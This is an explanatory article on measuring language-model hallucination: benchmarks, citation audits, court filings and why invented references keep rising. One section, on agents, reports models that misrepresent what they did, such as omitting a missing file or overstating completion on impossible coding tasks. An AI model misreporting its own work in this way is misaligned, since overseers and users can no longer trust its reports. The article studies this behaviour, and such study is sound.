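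By then the best models were below 1%, where a few grading mistakes could reorder the ranking. In late 2025 the company replaced the documents with more than 7,700 new ones, which it keeps private. They are up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and cover subjects such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex. One example, from a chip manual, explains which pins determine how a device starts up.

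| Model | Old documents, August 2025 | New documents, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high effort) | over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 13.6% |

The two columns cannot be read as one trend, because the test changed between them. Besides the harder texts, the later version has a new prompt, which forbids inference and outside knowledge and caps each summary at 20% of the original's length. Joining the columns would make GPT-5 appear to have become at least seven times worse within months.

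Counting by summary probably adds to the jump, because longer texts allow longer summaries. If each statement independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with five statements has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of containing at least one unsupported statement, and a summary with twenty has about an 18% chance.

Even within the new set, newer and more capable models don't always do better. Gemini 3 Pro failed about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from the previous generation. Reasoning may be part of the cause, because a model that connects two facts the document leaves unconnected breaks the rule against inference, even if the connection is correct. This is a guess, and the grader could also be at fault. On a collection of deliberately difficult summaries that people had labeled, the best automatic detectors reached a balanced accuracy of only 62%,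 where guessing would give 50%. Vectara also sells HHEM and a tool for correcting the errors it finds, so it has a commercial interest in both the problem and the grader.

### Google's FACTS tests

Google's FACTS suite, launched in December 2025, runs the same models through four separate tests, which makes it easier to see whether different abilities improve together. The scores below are from the launch and show the percentage of acceptable answers.

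| Test | Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Answer a request using only a supplied document | 74 | 69 | 70 |
| Parametric | Answer factual questions from training alone | 63 | 76 | 56 |
| Search | Answer harder questions with a search tool | 64 | 84 | 78 |
| Multimodal | Answer questions about an image | 47 | 46 | 44 |

Between the two Gemini generations, scores rose by 13 points on recall and 20 on search, fell by five on grounding, and hardly changed on image questions. The average rose from 62 to 69, so it doesn't show the decline in grounding. The grounding result is consistent with the summarization test, where Gemini 3 Pro also did poorly at keeping to a text.

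An answer can lose credit because the model abstained or left out something essential, so the gap between a score and 100 isn't a rate of false outputs. On the grounding test, a reply also fails if it keeps to the document but doesn't address the request.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that Google designed the tests and that Google's own model came first. It adds that Google used outside material, including Wikipedia and the Brave search engine, kept some questions private and published its methods. The conflict of interest matters less when comparing two Gemini models, and Google had no obvious reason to want the newer one to score lower than the older one on one of the four tests.

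### Long answers with browsing

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it measured the share of wrong claims in long answers, with and without web browsing. One of its tests, FActScore, asks for biographies. Without browsing, OpenAI found errors in 24.2% of o3's claims and 3.7% of those by GPT-5's reasoning version. With browsing, it found errors in 5.7% and 1.0%.

Browsing removed about three quarters of the errors for both o3 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 was far more accurate with or without it. But the older GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers, had an error rate of 5.6% without browsing. Much of GPT-5's advantage over o3 therefore came from reversing the decline in accuracy between GPT-4o and o3. On two similar tests about concepts and objects, GPT-4o had a slightly lower error rate than GPT-5's reasoning version, and both rates were below 1.5%.

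Tests on which models score this well can't measure much further progress. Tests made of short questions have the same problem once a model can search. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 95% on SimpleQA with search, and about 3% of the answers that test counts as correct are probably faulty.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tried to make a test that would stay difficult even for models with web search. It has 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness would testify that, the night before the crime, the mechanic mentioned plans to visit his mother a thousand miles away. The model must say whether a court would admit the testimony.

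For the first three subjects, the test works as follows:

1. The model answers the question and must cite a source for each factual claim.
2. Another model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question. This happens twice, so the model gives three answers in all.
3. A grading program picks five claims from each answer and searches the web for the cited sources. It reads them in full where it can, including PDFs.
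4. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist, if its details are wrong or if it doesn't support the claim.

The rate is the number of failed claims divided by the number checked. Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the grader rejects the whole answer if it contains an invented package, function or installation command.

A failed claim can still be true. Without search, a model has to remember a suitable source as well as the fact, and if it attaches a correct statement to the wrong paper, the claim fails. These rates are therefore much higher than the share of false statements in ordinary answers. In the table, each is an average over the four subjects:

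| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 64.8% | – |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 46.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | – |
| GLM-4.7, reasoning | 77.1% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.8% | – |

The figures for GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 come from an update in June 2026, and the others from February. OpenAI's models improved with each of the three versions listed, by 18 points in all. Z.ai's GLM models barely improved, although GLM-5 had given far fewer false answers than GLM-4.7 on AA-Omniscience, mainly by abstaining. Fan and colleagues found that models abstain much more on short questions than in long answers, which may be why a gain from abstaining doesn't carry over.

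Search roughly halved the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by about 30% for GPT-5.2. In the questions about research papers, the grader reported separately on whether the source was real and whether it supported the claim:

| Model | Search | Source missing or misdescribed | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | Off | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| | On | 6.4% | 51.6% |
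| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| | On | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, the typical failure was citing a real paper for something it doesn't contain. A reader who only checks that the paper exists will miss this. The researchers' example is a claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its designers required answers that don't change over time.

This is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models couldn't open PDF links that their searches returned. They could find a paper's title and perhaps its abstract, but not the details they then wrote about. GPT-5.2 retrieved more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedias, which are easier to read online. That may explain some of Claude's lead, so the lead doesn't necessarily mean that Claude reads its sources more carefully.

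Search didn't always reduce hallucinations. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it. In programming, search halved GPT-5.2's rate to 15.8%, but Claude's rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

In the subjects that required citations, the hallucination rate rose in longer conversations. Each answer becomes part of the text that the model continues from, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers appeared again later. In programming, the rate fell as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think this is because users move from broad requests, such as building an application, to narrow ones, such as fixing a function, which give the model fewer opportunities to make things up.

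More reasoning had mixed effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate stayed between 44% and 47% at every setting tested. Models that reason longer also tend to write more detailed answers, so they make more claims that could be wrong.

The automatic grader is accurate enough to detect large differences between models, but a gap of two or three points is weak evidence of a real difference. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking just over 120 claims from ten answers, and they agreed on 92.5% of the judgments about whether a source supported a claim. The grader agreed with their joint verdict on 87.9%. The check covered only research questions, so the grader's accuracy in law and medicine is less certain.

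### Legal research tools

Most of the legal questions in that test came from an earlier study of commercial products. After lawyers submitted court filings that cited invented cases, legal publishers offered chatbots that retrieve documents from the publisher's own database and answer from them. Some publishers promised in their marketing that this would eliminate hallucinations, at least in citations.

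Varun Magesh and colleagues asked three such tools just over 200 questions in 2024 and published the results in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They counted a response as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. One tool gave the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The tool had relied on a real case that was no longer good law, an error that retrieval alone doesn't prevent.

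These rates can't be compared directly with the 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 35.6% for GPT-5.2 with search, so they don't show whether anything has improved since. The earlier study counted whole responses, while the later one counts individual claims and requires a citation for each. The publishers have also rebuilt their products since 2024, which makes the old results poor evidence about the tools that lawyers use now. They are still good evidence against the promise that retrieval would end the problem.

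### Missing images, missing figures and invented papers

A tester can also remove the material that a question depends on. The only correct response is then to say that it's missing. Any substantive answer must be made up, so the tester doesn't have to check it against a source.

In 2025, OpenAI removed the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and kept the questions. Its o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. o3's behavior looks a lot like Anton's syndrome, in which blind patients describe what they claim to see, but the resemblance may be superficial. A question about the label on a chart's vertical axis implies that there is a chart, and years of training on such questions, always with an image attached, would have rewarded giving a label.

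The improvement is large, but the task is narrow because a model can pass by checking whether any image is attached, which is much easier than reading one. On the FACTS questions that did include images, GPT-5 gave an acceptable answer less than half the time.

*HALC-Bench*, by Dilmegani, is a harder version with text. Models are asked for a figure that a document doesn't contain, at different positions in a very long input, and get credit for not making up evidence for it. In results from August 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, GLM-5.1 87.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its result isn't comparable with the others.

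GPT-5.5 almost never made up a figure that was absent from a document, but it had a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, where it guessed on most of the facts it couldn't recall. This is probably because a model can search a document and find that a figure isn't there, but it has no comparable list of everything it learned in training. Either score alone is therefore a poor guide to how GPT-5.5 performs on the other kind of task.

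Models are also fairly good at recognizing things that don't exist. In a smaller experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues used the same question templates to ask some models about invented artworks and papers and about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and made more things up about the obscure ones, as one would expect from the research on familiar and unfamiliar names.

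It also complicates the comparison with Schnider's amnesic patients, most of whom answered none of the questions about invented things. These models did best on questions about completely invented things, so a fairer comparison would ask both patients and models about things they had come across once or twice.

### Agents that leave out what stopped them

Many models now work as agents, which open files, run programs and take other steps before reporting back. Agents can produce a kind of false output that a list of factual questions can't detect. Suppose someone asks an agent for total sales across twelve regions, and one region's file is missing. If the agent adds up the other eleven and reports the result as the total, its arithmetic may be correct and every sentence about the eleven regions true, but the report still misleads the reader because the agent didn't mention the missing file.

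OpenAI ran a similar test in 2025, giving models programming tasks that they couldn't complete with what was available. o3 misrepresented what it had done in 47% of cases, compared with 17% for GPT-5. The newer model was much more honest about what it lacked both here and in the test with missing charts.

In November 2026, however, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's other alignment tests, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on the problem, which it calls "Blocker Deception".

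"Deception" is a strong word for an omission. It implies an aim to mislead, which the clinical definition of confabulation rules out, and an incomplete report isn't enough to establish that aim. Training could produce the same behavior if graders gave higher marks to reports that looked finished, much as a guess scores better than "I don't know" on ordinary tests.

Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause of the omissions, at least when the agent has run into the obstacle directly. An error message about an absent file is part of the text that the model works from when it writes its report. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which they couldn't have done if the models had no record of what had gone wrong.

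## Invented references and false answers in real use

The best current models rarely invent references in a simple literature review, whereas the free version of ChatGPT invented more than half of its references on that task in 2023. But invented references kept increasing in published papers until at least early 2026, and courts have dealt with more of them too. Invented references can increase even as models improve because their number also depends on how many people use models, which models they use and whether they check the results.

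### The same prompts three years later

The 2023 figure comes from *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* by Walters and Wilder (2023). In the first week of April that year, they told ChatGPT to act as an academic researcher and write a paper of about 2,000 words with at least five scholarly sources. They used 42 topics typical of first-year courses at American universities, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They gave each topic to both GPT-3.5, which was free, and GPT-4, which cost $20 a month.

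Walters and Wilder then searched library catalogs, Google Scholar and publishers' websites for all 636 works the two models had cited. They counted a work as real if they found one with the same or nearly the same title and authors, even if the citation gave the wrong journal or page number.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Works cited | 222 | 414 |
| Invented, all works | 55% | 18% |
| Invented, journal articles | 73% | 18% |
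| Invented, books | 23% | 8% |
| Invented, book chapters | 70% (of 10) | 70% (of 23) |
| Real works cited with a substantive error | 43% | 24% |

The share of cited works that were invented was about two thirds lower for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 cited nearly twice as many works per paper. The number of invented works across the 42 papers therefore fell by only about 40%, from roughly 122 to 75.

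In November 2026, Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, reported what happened when they sent the same prompts to recent models. This was one of 50 widely cited findings about language models that they tested again, using 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding they repeated the original set-up and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with a model's release date. They then compared the line's value on September 30, 2026, with the original result:

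relative effect = effect on the trend line in September 2026 ÷ effect in the original study

A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as ever, and 0 means it has gone. Queen and Zou call a finding "expired" if the value is 0.2 or less. By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired. Another 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger. The effects that disappeared lasted about 16 months on average after publication, according to Губайловский's Russian news report on the work, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*.

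Invented references are among the expired findings. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely produced any, and Turner (2026), in a blog post about the results, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate for the most advanced models as at or approaching zero. But if the effect is simply the share of invented references, the finding could expire when that share fell from 55% to a fifth of that, or 11%, which would still leave one reference in nine fake. Individual models can also do much worse than the trend line, and Queen and Zou report that some still invent references.

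Two related problems, errors in niche fields and invented names of software packages, had eased but not disappeared. A package is ready-made code that programmers install by name. An invented name can be dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to make up.

The broad topics may explain why references improved more. Thousands of web pages mention the standard books on Stonehenge, and a model asked for five sources can give the five that appeared most often in its training data. On the much narrower research questions that Fan and colleagues asked, GPT-5.2 without web search still cited a missing or misdescribed source for 28% of claims. The near-zero result is good evidence about student essays on familiar subjects, but not about every request for a reference.

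### Why new studies still report high rates

Other studies from 2026 give a much worse impression. *GhostCite* (2026), published in February, tested 13 models on generating citations in various research fields. All of them invented some, at rates from 14% to 95%. In April, a feature in Nature (2026) mentioned a test in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fabricated nearly a fifth of its 176 references.

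Some of the difference comes from the age of the models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models, and found that the median model was 474 days old when the publication evaluating it appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications evaluated a model at least a year old. Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, evaluate newer models. In 2024 the median model in a preprint was 226 days old, compared with 504 days in a journal article. Turner cites a study on teaching that appeared in April 2026 and drew conclusions about generative AI from GPT-4o. Someone who judges current models by newly published papers will therefore usually be reading about models from the previous year or earlier.

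Newer models can invent references too. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from February and March 2026 that turned 70 recommendations from four sets of orthopedic surgery guidelines into questions. Five medical students each put all 70 questions to a paid version of ChatGPT and asked for references, which gave 350 answers and 2,736 references. The students classed 195 of the references (7.1%) as fabricated. Fewer than half of the references were correct in every detail, and only 28 answers had a reference list without errors.

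ChatGPT could search the web, but the researchers didn't record when it did. They also defined fabrication more broadly than Walters and Wilder had, counting studies missing from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and references whose PubMed number belonged to no study. Some of the 195 may therefore be real works with a wrong number. An earlier study had found a rate of 7.9% for the smaller GPT-4o mini, but Bernstein and colleagues warn against comparing the two because the questions, guidelines and search settings differed.

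### News questions and ordinary conversations

Most people don't ask chatbots for references, and a wrong answer about the news leaves no public record. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the best-known study of such answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries had asked the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news in May and June. They judged about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

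That figure covers more than false outputs. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, such as when the cited article didn't support the claim. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. Some of those came from outdated information, as when ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death. The products differed greatly, and 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems.

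In a smaller version of the study that the BBC ran in December 2024, 51% of answers had a significant problem. In 2025, BBC journalists found such problems in 37% of the answers they judged. The questions changed between rounds, so easier questions may explain some of the fall. Both rounds predate GPT-5 and later models, which makes 45% a poor estimate for today's products.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the system card reported its models' error rates on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could search the web, and another model checked their claims.

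| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% |

These figures reflect ordinary use better than any list of trivia questions does, and they show a clear improvement. The choice of version also matters, since GPT-5's quick answers were more than twice as likely to contain a major error as its reasoned ones.

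In December 2025, OpenAI reported errors in 6.2% of GPT-5.2's answers to a set of real ChatGPT questions, down from 8.8% for GPT-5.1. The questions were different from those used in August, and the August figure for whole answers counted only major errors, so these results don't show that GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5.

In March 2026 OpenAI compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 on prompts where users had flagged a factual error. GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false, and its answers were 18% less likely to contain an error. Prompts chosen this way probably favor a newer model, because they include questions that an older model happened to get wrong once and might get right on a second try.

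The company chose the questions, built the grader and decided what to publish, so these results are weaker evidence than an outside test on the same conversations would be. Outsiders would need access to the conversations to run that test. Still, each comparison uses the same questions for both models, and all the comparisons found a difference in the same direction.

### Finding invented references among 111 million

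Invented references that remain in scientific papers can be counted, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical papers.

They checked each reference by its title:

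1. A program looked for the title in two large databases of research, allowing for small differences in spelling. It matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed items that weren't academic works, such as news articles, and corrected titles that software had extracted badly. After another search, 1.54% remained unmatched.
3. The program searched for the rest on Google Scholar. It accepted a reference if it found the work itself or at least three other records that mentioned it.

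Many of the unmatched references were real but cited obscure journals or had titles that the software had garbled. Such references were common before ChatGPT existed, so Zhao and colleagues measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, rather than labelling individual references as invented.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1.0% of references were unmatched in that month and 1.3% in a later one. If papers in the later month contained a million references, the excess of 0.3 percentage points would give an estimate of 3,000 references invented by models. Zhao and colleagues also allowed for changes in which journals people cite, because a shift toward journals that are hard to match would otherwise look like a rise in invented references.

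The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from the middle of 2024. By August 2025 the estimates were:

| Collection | Main subjects | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science, law | 1.91% | 767 |
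| PubMed Central | Medicine, biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The study's best-known figure, 146,932 invented references in 2025, is partly a forecast. The data stop in August, and Zhao and colleagues estimated the remaining months by assuming that exponential growth would continue.

The method attributes any rise in unmatched references to language models, even if something else caused it. For instance, databases may not yet list the newest papers, which would make recent references harder to match, although searching Google Scholar should limit this. Such causes are less likely to explain the whole rise because arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), as did individual papers with more of these signs. The method also misses some invented references, because it accepts real titles with the wrong authors and invented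 titles that enough other papers have already copied.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The article that Retraction Watch described, in which 12 of 14 references didn't exist, is therefore unusual. More often, an author probably accepts a list of suggested references that are mostly real and doesn't notice the invented one.

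Papers with invented references tend to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last-named authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those of similar papers without invented references. The fake references tend to credit famous people. When the credited author was a real researcher, that person had on average 69% more publications than authors credited in comparable real references. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can switch off a model's default refusal to answer, though another possible explanation is that models produce common names more often.

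Existing checks catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% get past arXiv's moderators, who don't routinely inspect reference lists. They also followed 2,241 papers from bioRxiv into journals and found that 85% of the invented references remained after peer review. Even specialists in AI miss them. Goldman reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (January 2026) that the conference's accepted papers contained more than 100 invented references.

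### A stricter count in medicine

A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University tried to identify individual fake references in PubMed Central, and published its results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Topaz told 林 (2026), in an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the project began after a chatbot added a fake reference to a commentary Topaz was polishing. Topaz studies AI and had checked the references, but only the journal's editor noticed the fake.

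According to MedPage Today (2026), the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references that it could verify.

| | 2023 | 2025 | First 7 weeks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one fabricated reference | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | 4.0 | – | 56.9 |

The proportion of papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold, and the number of fabricated references per paper rose about fourteenfold. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that many of the fakes appear in review articles, which doctors use when they write guidelines. Journals had not corrected or retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

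The two audits show the same trend but very different rates of fake references. The papers in Topaz's audit had about 39 verified references each, so 57 fakes per 10,000 papers is about 0.015% of references. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for the same collection a few months earlier, about 18 times as high.

The two teams' aims may explain much of this gap. Topaz's team had to decide whether each of 97 million references was fake. Even a tiny share of false alarms would have outnumbered the real cases, so the team had reason to be cautious, and Topaz told MedPage Today that the audit had probably caught "just the tip of the iceberg". Zhao and colleagues could count fakes that are indistinguishable from ordinary matching failures, but they risked counting some of those failures as fakes. The rise in invented references is well established, but their number in the medical literature is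 uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

### Court filings

Court decisions also record invented references, because opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look up every case in a filing. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions that deal with material invented by AI, mostly citations of nonexistent cases. It listed about 120 decisions in May 2025 and more than 500 by that November. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, October 2026) referred to sanctions in over 2,000 court cases. If that total is comparable with Charlotin's, the number roughly quadrupled in eleven months. Some of those cases may not have ended in sanctions, since Charlotin also lists decisions in which the judge imposed no penalty.

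These numbers can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Judges have also become more alert, so the list is growing partly because they catch more cases. And a decision may come months after the filing, which may have relied on a model that was already old.

Being caught doesn't always make people more careful. Masnick (2026) described how lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, cited fake cases and then submitted a corrected brief that contained more of them.

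### How the rate can fall while the count rises

Leaving aside copies of earlier fakes, the number of invented references that reach print is the product of three quantities:

invented references in print = references that people request from models × share invented × share that nobody catches

Here is an illustration with invented amounts of use, in which nobody checks anything:

| | Early model | Later model |
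|---|---|---|
| References requested | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Share invented | 55% | 1% |
| Invented references | 550 | 1,000 |

The later model is 55 times less likely to invent a reference, but people use it 100 times as much, so the number of invented references rises by a factor of about 1.8. The number would have fallen only if use had grown less than 55-fold.

The same reasoning applies to the rates in the audits, because Zhao and colleagues divide by all the references in papers, including those that authors found themselves. Suppose models supply 1% of a field's references and invent 20% of those. Then 0.2% of all references are fake. If models later supply 30% of the references and invent only 1% of those, the published rate rises to 0.3%, even though the models' own rate has fallen by 95%.

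The increase in users can't fully explain growth of 100 times. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, an eightfold rise. If the rate had fallen from 55% to 1%, the count would have dropped by more than 80% even with eight times the use. But the free models of 2024 and 2025 hadn't reached 1%. If the rate had fallen only to 20%, roughly the figure Nature gave for GPT-4o, eight times the use would have nearly tripled the count. Researchers may also have begun to ask for references much more often. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the steep rise from mid-2024 reflects new search and research tools that supply citations automatically.

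**Old and free models** also have a disproportionate effect on the overall rate of invented references. Suppose 90% of requests go to a model that invents 1% of its references and the other 10% go to an older one that invents 20%. The overall rate is 2.9%, and the older model produces more than two thirds of the fakes. Developers retire old models from their own chatbots, but other companies can keep them in their products longer, and anyone who has downloaded an open model can use it indefinitely. Researchers who test only the best models therefore learn little about the worst references that people receive. Choosing a better tool would help some users now. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, writes that academic search tools almost never invent references.

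Changes in how carefully people check references can offset a model's improvement or add to it. If a model invents 2% of its references and people catch half of the fakes, 1% of all its references are fakes that get through. If a better model invents only 1% but people trust it too much to check, the result is the same. No study has measured whether people check less as models improve. Topaz's experience shows that even an expert who checks can miss a fake.

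Some invented references also spread without any new error by a model. Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) summarizes the case of an article attributed to a scholar named Williamson, who never wrote it. Other papers cite the article, and each new citation makes it look more genuine. Google Scholar makes this easier by creating entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have increased steeply since 2024. An author who copies one of them adds another citation without using a language model.

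### Looking for a turn

The series from Zhao and colleagues ends in August 2025, with no sign of a plateau by then, so if better models are going to reduce the count, the fall should appear in later data. The biomedical audit extends to February 2026. It found that 1 in 277 papers was affected in the seven weeks of 2026 it covered, up from 1 in 458 for the whole of 2025. But the 2025 figure is an average over a year of growth, so the rate at the end of that year was probably already well above 1 in 458. Seven weeks of data can't show whether the rate is still rising or starting to level off.

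Those papers were also written too early to test the newest models. A medical paper published in January 2026 had typically spent months in review, so its authors probably compiled most of the references in 2025 or before. The two models that Queen and Zou name as rarely inventing references came out later. The court cases continue into the autumn of 2026, but they also involve delays, and there is no total from which to calculate a rate.

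Any decline in invented references should appear first in preprints, because authors can post them within days of finishing. But a decline on arXiv alone could reflect either better models or arXiv's own rules. Tay reports that arXiv now bans authors for a year if they submit AI output they haven't checked, which gives them a reason to look up their references whatever model they use. If invented references fell just as fast on servers without such a penalty, better models would be the likelier explanation.
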